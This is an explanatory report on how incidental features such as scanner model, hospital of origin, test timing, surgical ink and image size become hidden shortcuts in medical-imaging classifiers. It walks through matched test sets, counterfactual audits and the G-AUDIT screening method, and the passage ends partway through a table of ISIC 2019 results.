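# Incidental metadata features as hidden decision drivers in deployed models

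## What incidental features are and how a model comes to use them

A machine-learning classifier learns to make a decision from examples, such as X-rays paired with diagnoses or loan applications paired with a record of who repaid. Its designers want it to base the decision on particular content, called the intended feature, such as the fracture line in an X-ray. But every input also has properties that come from how and when it was produced, its format and its source. An incidental feature is a property of this kind that nobody meant the model to decide on.

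When an incidental feature happens to correlate with the right answer in the training data, a rule that uses it will score well. Researchers call such a rule a shortcut. The problem often appears only when the model receives inputs for which the correlation no longer holds.

### Device, timing, formatting and provenance

Device features identify the equipment that produced an input. *ShortKit-ML*, a framework for finding shortcuts in medical-imaging models, cites a study in which the model of the scanner strongly predicted whether an X-ray had a hip-fracture label.

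The time of a lab test is a less obvious incidental feature. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, used the records of 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals to predict who would be alive three years later. Of the patients with a normal white blood cell count at 4 am, 85.4% survived. Patients tested at 4 pm did better even when the count was abnormal: 93.0% survived with a low count and 91.4% with a high one. The hour of the test doesn't affect a patient's health, but doctors mostly see sick patients in the middle of the night, so a 4 am test is a sign that somebody was worried. Among the 174 laboratory tests where timing or result improved the prediction, timing did better than the result in 118.

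Formatting includes layout, spacing and letter case. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which changing a prompt's formatting, but not its meaning, shifted accuracy by up to 76 points on some language models. Another 2024 comparison found that GPT-4 was less sensitive to formatting than GPT-3.5 but was still affected by it. All of these models are now several generations old.

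Provenance means where a piece of data came from and who or what produced it. The standard example is PASCAL VOC, a public image collection and competition that gathered its pictures automatically from the photo-sharing site Flickr. About one fifth of the horse pictures carried a watermark in the lower left corner (*Explainable Deep One-Class Classification*, 2020), which neither organisers nor participants noticed for many years (*Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, 2019). In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), researchers removed the watermark from a horse picture, and the classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they pasted it onto a sports car in a green meadow, the classifier labelled the car a horse. A deep neural network in the same study based its decisions on the object's appearance instead.

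### How they get into the model

The most obvious way for a model to get an incidental feature is through an explicit column in its input table, such as the hour of a test or the type of device. Anyone who reads the list of inputs can find that column and delete it.

Deleting a metadata field may leave its information in the data itself. JPEG compression, sharpening and a camera's focal length all leave low-level signals in an image's pixels, mostly invisible to the eye. Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues call these signals metadata traces in *Invisible Shortcuts* (2026). Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues found in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (2025) that even an image's original height and width can be recovered after it has been resized and cropped to a standard size. Text also has traces, such as doubled spaces or leftover markup.

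Missing values can also inform a model's predictions, because doctors tend not to order a test when they suspect nothing abnormal. A missing result is therefore a clue to how ill the patient looked. *Clinical Context Is More Important than Data Quantity* calls this "informative presence". *Preserving Informative Presence* compared a model that used five vital signs and age with one that also had a yes-or-no entry for whether anyone had ordered laboratory tests. Even without the test results, that entry raised the model's AUC, a score on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, from 0.831 to 0.849. The gain was larger in *Missingness-aware machine learning using routine laboratory data for distinguishing hepatitis from cirrhosis*, where entries that marked missing values raised one model's AUC from 0.754 to 0.841.

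Developers disagree about whether to use this gain. The team behind *MIASurviveMTP*, a survival model for patients who need massive blood transfusions, deliberately left such entries out. They reasoned that if a hospital started filling in height and weight automatically, the signal would disappear and the model could fail silently. Because the standard values they had put in blank cells might also reveal which cells had been blank, they reran the models with random values, and performance dropped slightly. *Imputation and Missing Indicators for Handling Missing Longitudinal Data* warns that if a doctor orders a specialised test because of a suspicion, a model that picks up the order may only repeat that suspicion.

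### Two scanners, worked through

Suppose a hospital wants a model that finds fractures and will test it on 1,000 X-rays. Scanner A is in the emergency department, and scanner B is in an outpatient clinic.

| | Fracture | No fracture | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner A | 40 | 160 | 200 |
| Scanner B | 16 | 784 | 800 |
| Both | 56 | 944 | 1,000 |

One in five X-rays from scanner A shows a fracture, compared with one in fifty from scanner B. A model that has learned only to tell the scanners apart would give every image from A a high fracture score and every image from B a low one, regardless of what the bone looks like.

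AUC stands for "area under the curve", but the definition in terms of pairs is easier to work with. As Gneiting and Walz (2019), in *Receiver operating characteristic (ROC) movies, universal ROC (UROC) curves*, set it out, AUC is the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, with a tie counting as half. Here there are 56 × 944 = 52,864 ways to pair a fracture with a non-fracture:

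- The fracture comes from A and the non-fracture from B in 40 × 784 = 31,360 pairs. The model ranks these correctly.
- Both images come from the same scanner in 40 × 160 + 16 × 784 = 18,944 pairs. These are ties.
- The fracture comes from B and the non-fracture from A in 16 × 160 = 2,560 pairs, which the model ranks the wrong way round.

The AUC is therefore (31,360 + 18,944/2) / 52,864, or about 0.77. On a random test set from this hospital, this score would look like a modest but real ability to find fractures.

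Scanner A is associated with fractures because it is in the emergency room, where injured people go. The department is a confounder, a variable linked to both the input and the outcome, which makes one seem to explain the other.

A matched test set removes the advantage because its positive and negative cases have the same mix of incidental features. If we keep all 56 fractures and pick four non-fractures from the same scanner for each one, we get 160 non-fractures from A and 64 from B. There are now 2,560 correct pairs and 2,560 incorrect pairs, and all other pairs tie, so the AUC is exactly 0.5.

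Or suppose the hospital swaps the two machines. The patients stay the same, but 40 of the 56 fractures now come from scanner B, and the model's AUC falls to about 0.23, well below guessing. This is a distribution shift, meaning that the data a model receives in use follow a different pattern from its training data.

Real models will rarely be this extreme. A model that used both bone and scanner would lose part of its AUC under matching, and the size of the loss would give a rough idea of how much the scanner contributed. However, matching can balance only recorded variables.

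### Why training settles on the easy cue

Training adjusts the model to reduce its errors on the examples. Relying on the scanner reduces errors too, and nothing in the training procedure marks the fracture line as the intended feature. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new images with the same arrangement. When the researchers broke the link between shape and position, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned the position. A test set with the original arrangement could not have exposed this, because the position rule and the shape rule give the same answers on those images.

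When several cues work equally well, networks tend to use the simplest. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021) found, for instance, that networks rely on colour over orientation. Its explanation is that far more of a network's possible parameter settings correspond to simple rules than to complicated ones, so training is more likely to land on a simple one. Networks can even ignore the more complex cue entirely. In an experiment described in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), each image joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a car or truck, and either half was enough to give the label. The trained networks used only the digit. Replacing the vehicle had no effect, and larger networks did no better.

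A model can rely on an incidental feature even when another feature predicts the label better. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separate predictivity (how reliably a feature indicates the label) from availability (how easily a model can extract it). They built artificial data in which the intended feature indicated the right label 90% of the time and the shortcut did so less often, then amplified the shortcut's signal in the input. With enough amplification, the networks relied mainly on the shortcut. The study counted a network as biased only if it relied on the shortcut more than the best possible classifier would. Linear models showed little bias, but a single nonlinear hidden layer was enough to produce it, and deeper networks showed more. In an image version of the experiment, making an object larger had the same effect as amplification.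 This suggests why a model might rely on scanner noise, which is spread over a whole X-ray, more than on a hairline fracture.

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, turn the preference into arithmetic. They treat training as compression. A rule p takes L(p) bits to describe, plus on average D(p) extra bits per training example because its predictions are imperfect. With N examples, the rule with the lowest total

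L(p) + N × D(p)

wins. A shortcut has a small L and a large D, so small data sets favour it. In the two-scanner hospital, knowing the scanner leaves about 0.26 bits of uncertainty per X-ray about whether there is a fracture. A rule that read bone perfectly would save all of that, some 258 bits over 1,000 images. It would beat the scanner rule only if its description were less than 258 bits longer, and for a model that starts from nothing, recognising a fracture must take far more than that. (A model already trained on other X-rays would pay less.)

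More data should therefore help, but only up to a point, because the same theory predicts that very large data sets make it worthwhile to learn complicated incidental cues as well. Marty and colleagues' experiments with coloured digits and watermarks are consistent with this prediction. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that the field still has no single formal definition of a shortcut feature, though the informal definitions share the idea that shortcuts are easy to learn.

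### Four claims that people run together

"The model uses the scanner" can mean several things, and they need different evidence.

1. The feature goes with the label. Scanner A produces more fracture images than scanner B.
2. The feature is readable from the input. Something in the pixels gives the scanner away.
3. The model relies on the feature. Its output changes when the scanner changes and everything else stays fixed.
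4. The reliance does harm.

Researchers can check whether an incidental feature correlates with the label by counting how often the two occur together in the data set. Testing whether the model encodes the feature takes more work. Researchers usually freeze the model and train a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict the feature from the model's embeddings, the lists of numbers it uses to represent inputs internally. If the probe succeeds, the embeddings contain information about the feature, but the model may not use it to make decisions.

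In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) show that models can encode a feature about equally well yet differ greatly in how much their performance varies with it. They trained chest X-ray models to detect fluid around the lungs and measured how well a probe could recover the patient's age. Some models learned from data in which patients with and without fluid had similar ages, others from data with an 11-year gap. Among models that encoded age about equally well, performance differed by an average of 1.6% per decade of patient age after training on similar ages and by 47% after training with the gap. Age is a fact about the patient rather than the recording, but probes for recording features have the same limitation. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* argues that encoding leads to fairness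 gaps. That may well be true on average, but a probe score cannot show whether it is true of a particular model.

Showing that a model relies on a feature requires an intervention. A counterfactual audit submits pairs of inputs that differ only in the suspected feature and compares the outputs; the edited horse pictures are an early example. Text is easy to edit, and tools such as *perturber* (2026) automate the work by doubling spaces or stripping out markup. X-rays are harder because patients can't be exposed to radiation again just to test a classifier, so matching is often the practical substitute. Changed outputs also need checking. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) tested four language models over 140,000 generations and traced much of the accuracy difference between prompt formats to answers that the scoring software could not parse. In those cases, the prompt format changed how the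 answer was written but may not have changed the model's judgement.

Reliance on an incidental feature can be harmless even when it is proven. *Spawrious* (2023) points out that people use context too, and it treats reliance as harmful when a background alone can trigger a label with no matching object in the picture. Stojnić and colleagues say harm depends on whether the correlation stays stable. By that standard, the scanner rule is safe as long as the machines stay where they are. It is still nearly useless to an emergency doctor, who already knows which department the patient is in.

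### Purpose and deployment

The scanner is incidental because the hospital asked about fractures. If the hospital had wanted software to sort old images by scanner, the scanner would be the intended feature and the fracture would be incidental. Whether the hour of a 4 am blood test is incidental also depends on the task. The hour is a nuisance in a study of what white blood cells reveal about disease but a useful input to a forecast of who will die, and Agniel and colleagues argue against treating it as noise.

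Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, found that what researchers call spurious also depends on their purpose. In statistics, a spurious correlation is one without a causal link between the two variables. Only 12 of the 287 machine-learning papers they classified used a causal criterion. The others objected to a correlation because it failed to generalise (126 papers), was irrelevant to the task (104), did harm (80) or was not something a human would use (53), and some papers gave more than one reason. These standards can conflict. For example, the brightness of the night sky does not cause the tides, but both depend on the moon, so a model could predict tides from it quite well.

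*Combining Missing Data Imputation and Internal Validation in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* counts a clinical model as deployed once it is available, online or even just in a publication, for use on a new patient. This report uses "deployed" more strictly, for models whose outputs reach users or feed decisions outside a research study. The horse classifier was a competition method, and the Boston survival models were research tools. Studying models like these can show that a mechanism exists and how strong it can get, but a claim about a product needs a test of that product or records of its use.

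## X-ray classifiers that read the scanner and the hospital

The Mount Sinai health system in New York had much the same problem as the imaginary hospital with two scanners, but on a larger scale. In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) collected 23,602 hip X-rays of 9,024 patients there, taken on 12 machines between 2008 and 2016. About 3% showed a fracture. The researchers wanted to know what besides fractures a model could detect in these images, and whether a fracture detector would rely on that information.

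The researchers began with a neural network already trained on everyday photographs. They shrank each X-ray to 299 × 299 pixels, and the network turned it into an embedding of 2,048 numbers, which they compressed to ten. They then trained simple classifiers to predict 20 things from those ten numbers: whether there was a fracture, five patient traits (age, sex, body mass index, pain and a recent fall) and 14 hospital process variables, such as the scanner, the department, the technician and the date.

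All 20 classifiers did better than chance. The AUC was 1.00 for the scanner model, 0.98 for its manufacturer and 0.79 for whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority. For the fracture itself it was only 0.78. The team had reduced each variable to two values, so the perfect score means that the classifier could always tell the two most common scanners apart. (*ShortKit-ML* misreports this result. Its introduction has the scanner predicting fractures perfectly, when the perfect score was for recognising the scanner from the image.)

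The researchers also predicted fractures without the X-rays, using only the process variables known when the image was taken. This gave an AUC of 0.89, and adding the image didn't improve it. The circumstances of the X-ray therefore predicted fractures better than the information this model extracted from the image. This result didn't show whether the image model relied on those circumstances.

### How the matched test sets were built

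To find out, the team changed the test set and left the model alone. The procedure had five steps:

1. Take the 5,970 test images, none from a patient in the training data, and keep all 207 that show a fracture.
2. Choose the variables to balance and fill in missing values. For a category, "missing" became a value of its own. For most numbers, the median went into the gap.
3. Measure how different each fracture case is from each non-fracture case. Gower's method scores the difference on each variable from 0 to 1 and averages the scores. Two cases from the same scanner score 0 on that variable and two from different scanners score 1. For a number such as age, the score is the gap between the two cases divided by the range in the data.
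4. For each fracture, pick the most similar non-fracture that is still available, and never use one twice.
5. Run the already trained fracture model on the new set.

This gave sets of about 400 images, half of them showing fractures. For comparison, the researchers made a similar set with randomly chosen non-fractures.

| How the non-fractures were chosen | AUC of the fracture model |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 |
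| Matched on age and sex | 0.76 |
| Matched on all patient variables | 0.67 |
| Matched on patient and process variables | 0.52 |

Balancing age and sex made almost no difference. Also balancing body mass index, pain and falls brought the AUC down to 0.67, but these patient traits may not explain the whole drop. Matching on symptoms also evened out the odds of a fracture on the two most common scanners, which Badgeley and colleagues take as a sign that hospitals send patients with different symptoms to different machines. With everything balanced, the model was no better than guessing (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 0.58).

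The model was weak, though, and its design may have pushed it towards relying on the scanner. Its training data included only 572 X-rays with fractures, and software had inferred the labels from radiologists' notes. The compression to ten numbers kept whatever varied most between images, and the scanner was the best explanation for eight of the ten. The team accepted these simplifications because it wanted to compare many models rather than build a good one. The result shows that a fracture detector can work almost entirely from confounders, but not that most detectors do.

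### A fracture model that passed

Badgeley and colleagues ran the same test on a much better model, which Gale, Carneiro and colleagues had trained at the Royal Adelaide Hospital in Australia on about 45,000 hip images. *Detecting hip fractures with radiologist-level performance using deep neural networks* (2017) reported an AUC of 0.994 for this model. In the test, its AUC was 0.99 on the random comparison set and stayed at 0.99 on its own fully matched set.

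There are several possible reasons for the difference. The Adelaide data had a much higher fracture rate, 12% against 3%, and a radiologist had corrected many of the labels. A separate network also found the neck of the femur, the part of the thighbone where a hip fracture occurs, and cropped the image to it at full resolution. That removed the edges of the X-ray, where markers and other traces of the hospital often appear. Resolution alone probably doesn't explain much, because the AUC was only 0.035 lower when Gale and colleagues tried pre-trained networks that needed shrunken images.

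However, the Adelaide test was also easier to pass because there were fewer variables to match on and fractures were less strongly associated with hospital processes. All the test images came from the emergency department, so differences between departments could not help the model. Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues (2022) later noted in *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system* that the data did not include the exact scanner models or imaging settings. No matched set could therefore have balanced those variables.

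### What matching can and cannot prove

When a model falls to chance on a matched set, its scores carry little or no information about the diagnosis beyond the balanced variables. The Mount Sinai team balanced the scanner, the department and the other process variables together, so the 0.52 doesn't show how much the scanner or any other single variable contributed.

Some of the lost performance may also have come from legitimate medical signals. If fragile bone looks different on an X-ray, a model could reasonably use that difference as a sign of risk, but the difference stops being useful once every fracture patient has a comparison patient of the same age and build.

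A pass is good evidence when the score is as high as Adelaide's, because an unrecorded cue would have to separate nearly all the fractures from the non-fractures by itself. At Mount Sinai, all the process variables together reached only 0.89. A pass shows that the model can rank patients well without help from the scanner, but the model may still use that help when it is available.

A clinic needs a score above which the system reports a fracture, and a threshold chosen at one hospital may miss many fractures at another even if the model still ranks the X-rays well. When Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tested the Adelaide model on 81 X-rays from Stanford, the AUC was still 0.980. But at the threshold chosen in Adelaide, the model caught only 75% of the fractures, compared with 95.5% on the Adelaide X-rays. The researchers had to lower the threshold from 0.62 to 0.0001 to catch more than 95%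 at Stanford. They could not say what had shifted the scores, but they judged that the drop in sensitivity would make the system clinically unusable there without a new threshold.

Whether reliance on patient traits does harm depends partly on who uses the score. A doctor may already know that the patient is 80 and fell this morning. If the model has picked up the same facts from the image, the doctor counts them twice. Badgeley and colleagues simulated this with a formula that treats the model's score and the patient's details as independent evidence. It reached an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model that learned from both together. The difference was statistically significant but small, and the formula only roughly approximates how a doctor would combine the evidence.

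### Pneumonia and the hospital of origin

Much of the same team had already found the problem between hospitals. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The pneumonia rate was 34.2% at Mount Sinai and about 1% at the other two. Part of this gap arose because the software that labelled Mount Sinai's X-rays counted a case as positive even when the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

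A network trained to recognise the hospital correctly identified it in more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. On a test set that mixed the two, ranking every Mount Sinai patient as more likely to have pneumonia than every NIH patient gave an AUC of 0.861. A pneumonia model trained on both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on the mixed set, but 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on NIH images alone, where knowing the hospital doesn't help.

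The researchers then deliberately varied the correlation. They drew five samples of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every sample, 5% of patients had pneumonia, but the share of those cases from each hospital differed. The researchers trained a model on each sample and tested it on held-out patients from the same hospitals and on Indiana's X-rays.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC at the same two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
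|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the model scored on images from the hospitals it was trained on. This is stronger evidence than a matched test set alone, because the researchers controlled the correlation. The Indiana results are less certain because only 39 patients there had pneumonia, and the confidence intervals for the highest and lowest scores overlap.

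Zech and colleagues also looked for the parts of an image that identified the hospital. They divided X-rays from the NIH into 49 squares and found that, on average, about 36 of them could each identify the NIH on its own with at least 95% certainty. The corners were especially strong indicators, partly because technicians place metal tokens there to mark left and right. Covering the tokens would not have hidden the hospital, since most of the rest of the image also identified it.

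Using X-rays from only one hospital doesn't solve the problem either. At Mount Sinai, a network separated portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The researchers found out only afterwards that the two departments used different manufacturers' machines and that the emergency department's files had inverted colours.

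### COVID-19 detectors

In 2020 many research groups trained COVID-19 detectors on positive X-rays from one collection and negative X-rays from another. Any feature that identified the collection therefore also identified the diagnosis. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt this set-up with 408 positive images gathered from scientific publications and websites and 112,120 negative X-rays from the NIH.

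The resulting models did very well on new images from the same collections but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from Valencia in Spain. Simpler networks had the same problem, as did models trained in the other direction, on positive and negative X-rays that both came from the Valencia region. To test whether the Spanish patients simply had fewer visible signs of the disease, the researchers counted as positive only those X-rays on which a radiologist had noted such signs, but the gap remained.

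To see what the models were using, they first made saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that contribute most to a prediction. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted left-right markers, arrows, the image edges and the outline of the heart. However, a saliency map shows only where a model is sensitive. *Mask of Truth* found with photographs of the eye that a model can focus on the right region and still use the wrong feature in it.

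The second method was image translation. The team used generative adversarial networks, in which one network alters images while another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. They trained these to make COVID-negative X-rays look as if they came from the positive collection, and the reverse. The networks changed the cloudiness of the lungs, which is a real sign of the disease, but they also added or removed markers and altered the image borders. When the researchers ran the altered images through their classifiers, the classifiers reliably gave the opposite diagnosis. But each image combined several changes, so the test didn't show which of them affected the diagnosis.

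The most direct evidence came from editing one feature of an X-ray at a time. DeGrave and colleagues swapped the left-right markers between a COVID-19-positive and a COVID-19-negative X-ray, and the predictions moved towards the diagnosis that usually went with each marker. Swapping random patches of the same size had a smaller effect. Moving the collarbone region up to the top edge of the image also raised the predicted odds of COVID-19.

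Testing at another hospital may not reveal every such cue, because the same shortcut can raise the score there too. The models used the patient's position, which differed between positive and negative images in both pairs of collections.

Better data collection helps. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes classifiers that are each built to detect one kind of cue. It reports that image sharpness and contrast revealed the diagnosis in COVIDx, an early public COVID-19 collection, but not in three collections that medical professionals had put together. One of those three supplied the positive X-rays from Valencia, so a collection can pass this check and still cause problems when combined with another.

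### Knees, beer and refried beans

In the hip and chest studies, the models had a real disease to detect. Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024), in *The risk of shortcutting in deep learning algorithms for medical imaging research*, chose targets that a knee X-ray should not reveal. They trained models on images from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a large US study of knee disease, to predict whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. The models were more accurate than they should have been, and *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* describes the accuracy for beans as moderate.

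According to Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*, the models used confounders such as differences in X-ray equipment and markers of the clinical site. An algorithm could also learn to predict the year an X-ray was taken. Attempts to remove these cues had only marginal success. Hill reports that when the researchers blocked one cue, the model learned another that it had previously ignored.

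This experiment is a useful control because if a model can "predict" a dislike of beans from a knee X-ray, a similar score for a medically plausible target is not enough to show that the model has found anything medical. The diet result may reflect a real correlation, since eating habits may vary with body size or region, and these could leave some trace in the images. But that link would be indirect, and it wouldn't show that beans affect the knee.

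### Identical machines and edited X-rays

Using the same model of machine everywhere does not necessarily solve the problem, because individual machines can still differ. Photoacoustic imaging is a newer technique that sends laser pulses into tissue and records the sound waves they produce. In *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026) compared four photoacoustic machines of the same model and found differences in noise, laser energy and worn or broken sensors.

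Their main experiments used calf images of 295 people from two of the machines. About half had peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that supply the legs. The team corrected the images in five steps, which removed much of the visible difference between the machines. A network could still identify the machine with an AUC of 1.0. It scored 0.98 even from a patch of 3 × 3 millimetres, about 1% of the image.

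The researchers then trained disease classifiers on data in which the machine and the diagnosis were linked to different degrees. They measured the link with the phi coefficient, which is 0 when two yes-or-no variables are unrelated and 1 or −1 when one fully determines the other. The classifiers showed bias even at a strength of 0.25. At full strength, they predicted the diagnosis entirely from the machine. This may be partly because the machine was much easier to recognise than the disease, for which the AUC was only about 0.77.

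When the training data had no link between machine and diagnosis, the classifiers performed about equally well on both machines. Their early layers still contained information about the machine, but it did not seem to affect the decision much. This suggests that balancing the data can work even when cleaning the images fails. Balancing requires researchers to discard some of their data, though, which is a serious loss with only 295 patients. The two machines may also have differed more than identical ones would, because only one was a version certified for the European market.

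Another recent approach is to edit the X-ray itself. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that adds a chosen disease to a real chest X-ray and is designed to leave everything else unchanged. Radiologists judged about 93% of 800 edited images realistic. In existing research models, adding one disease also raised the predicted probability of others. Even in Ark+, the least affected model, adding a lung mass raised the scores for every other condition tested.

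The shortcut here is another disease rather than a trace of the scanner, but the method is a kind of counterfactual audit that used to be impractical for X-rays. Its weak point is the image editor. An enlarged heart appeared in 35% to 50% of images for which the researchers had requested some other disease, and in 92% of those for which they had requested fluid in the lungs, so some of the classifier's raised scores may have been correct. Training on edited images reduced reliance on the shortcut and improved accuracy on most conditions, but the new model tended to underestimate one disease when another was present.

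### Use on patients

None of these studies describes a model in routine patient care. Researchers built the Mount Sinai hip models for the experiment, and the pneumonia study only simulated a screening programme. The Adelaide model came closest to clinical use, but in 2022 Oakden-Rayner and colleagues still called their evaluation preclinical and planned a randomised trial as the next step.

DeGrave and colleagues trained their own COVID-19 models by following published recipes. Diagnostic Imaging's *Shortcuts are bad even for AI* refers to "algorithms used during the pandemic", which could be misread as meaning that these models were deployed. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* cites a review from a year into the pandemic that found a lack of clinically viable models, and names shortcut learning as a major reason.

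Badgeley and colleagues at Mount Sinai mention one product, a fracture detector called OsteoDetect that the US Food and Drug Administration had approved. Its maker reported that it raised its users' AUC from 0.84 to 0.89. OsteoDetect seems to have been trained on images with the fractures marked, which should make it less likely to rely on a shortcut, but the Mount Sinai team did not run it on a matched test set.

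## Skin-lesion classifiers, ink marks and image size

Unlike the X-ray studies, *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (Winkler, Fink and colleagues, 2019) tested a product that doctors could already buy, a skin cancer neural network approved as a medical device in Europe. The network was trained on more than 120,000 dermoscopic images, which are magnified photographs of the skin. The study tested whether gentian violet, the purple ink surgeons use to mark skin, would change the network's diagnoses.

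Photographing a mole twice does no harm, so the team could run a counterfactual audit on real patients. They photographed 130 lesions (107 benign moles and 23 melanomas), once without ink and once with it. They then cropped the pictures by hand to focus on the lesion, which removed the ink, and had the classifier score all three versions.

| Picture | Melanomas caught (sensitivity) | Benign moles cleared (specificity) | AUC |
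|---|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 95.7% | 84.1% | 0.969 |
| With ink | 100% | 45.8% | 0.922 |
| Cropped | 100% | 97.2% | 0.993 |

The classifier raised false alarms on 17 of the 107 benign moles when they had no ink markings and on 58 when they did, more than three times as many. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* reports that such markings increase false positives by 40%, but that is roughly the rise in percentage points. The change in sensitivity means little because it comes from a single melanoma.

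The AUC fell much less than the specificity because the ink raised the scores of both moles and melanomas. The classifier still ranked most melanomas above most moles, but many moles now scored above the alarm threshold. The Adelaide fracture model had the opposite problem at Stanford, where too many fractures scored below its threshold.

The classifier did better on the cropped pictures than on unmarked skin, so cropping seems to have done more than remove the ink. It may also have removed other distractions around the lesion or made the lesion larger in the frame. The comparison between marked and unmarked skin is therefore clearer evidence that the classifier relied on ink.

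### Why ink carries information

Doctors tend to mark lesions that already worry them, so ink, like a blood test at 4 am, is a sign that someone suspected a problem. Winkler and colleagues think ink may have been more common in the training pictures of melanomas, which would have taught the network to associate ink with melanoma. That would explain the result, but they tested the finished classifier, not its training data.

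Ink marks can still be linked to the diagnosis even when every lesion in a data set is cancerous. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* describes a network that distinguishes melanomas that have grown into deeper skin from those that have not. Its developers kept pictures with surgical markings, reasoning that all the lesions needed removal anyway, but acknowledged a theoretical risk that doctors might be more likely to outline the thick, suspicious-looking ones.

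In a clinic that marks only suspicious lesions, reliance on ink could even make the classifier look more accurate, because part of its score would reflect the doctor's suspicion rather than an independent assessment of the lesion. This reliance would cause harm when someone marked a harmless mole or a patient arrived with an unmarked melanoma.

The product, Moleanalyzer pro, is still on sale, but the 2019 results may not apply to the current version. According to the manufacturer FotoFinder's product page, *Moleanalyzer pro*, the online version can show a heat map of the areas that contributed most to a score, so that users can see whether artifacts may have influenced it. This could well help with a ring of purple ink, but it would help less with a cue spread across the whole picture, such as camera noise.

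### Screening the data before training

Winkler and colleagues could test for ink because it is visible and they had thought of it. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration developed G-AUDIT to find less obvious features that a model might rely on. Drenkow and colleagues described it in a 2025 preprint, and ICT&health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026) reported its publication in *npj Digital Medicine* that July.

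G-AUDIT examines a data set before anyone trains a diagnostic model on it, although it trains smaller models of its own to do so. It scores each recorded attribute, such as the patient's age or the year of the picture, on utility and detectability. Utility measures how much the attribute reveals about the label, and detectability measures how well a model can recover the attribute from the input. An attribute is a likely shortcut only if it scores high on both.

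The formula for utility is the mutual information between the attribute A and the label Y:

MI(A; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | A)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label, in bits, and H(Y | A) is the average uncertainty that remains once the attribute is known. In the imaginary hospital with two scanners, knowing the scanner reduces the uncertainty about a fracture from 0.31 bits to 0.26 bits, a difference of about 0.05 bits. G-AUDIT then rescales this difference and corrects it for chance, so that a perfect match between attribute and label scores 1.

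A useful cue can have a low score. Suppose half the lesions in a data set are malignant, and a mark agrees with the diagnosis for 63% of both the malignant and the benign lesions. Its utility is only about 0.05.

Detectability takes more work:

1. Split the data set into several parts and set one aside.
2. Train a model on the other parts to predict the attribute from the input alone.
3. Use it to predict the attribute for the part set aside, and repeat until every item has a prediction Â from a model that has never seen it.
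4. Calculate MI(A; Â), the mutual information between the real attribute and the predictions.

When the disease itself changes the picture, as skin cancer does, a model might guess the attribute by recognising the cancer rather than by detecting the attribute itself. Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this in *Data AUDIT*, an earlier version of the method. They left the pictures unchanged but gave each one a random tag, "present" or "absent", for an artifact that did not exist, and made the tags correlate with the diagnosis. When the correlation was strong enough, networks predicted the tag well above chance.

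*Data AUDIT* corrects for this by holding the diagnosis fixed:

CMI(Â; A | Y) = H(Â | Y) − H(Â | A, Y)

This is the information that the prediction and the attribute share beyond what both share with the diagnosis. For the imaginary artifact, it was indistinguishable from zero. G-AUDIT does much the same by training separate models on malignant and benign pictures, so the models can't use differences between the two groups of pictures.

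This correction would be a mistake when the inputs influence the outcome, as when an illness leads to death. Suppose injuries and infections are unrelated but both can kill. Among patients who died, those without injuries are more likely to have had an infection, so looking only at the dead creates a correlation between the two. G-AUDIT therefore uses the uncorrected score in such cases.

### The 25,331 pictures of ISIC 2019

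Drenkow and colleagues applied G-AUDIT to the training images of ISIC 2019, a public collection of skin-lesion images. They grouped the diagnoses as malignant or benign and left out images with missing attributes.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Location on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
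| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

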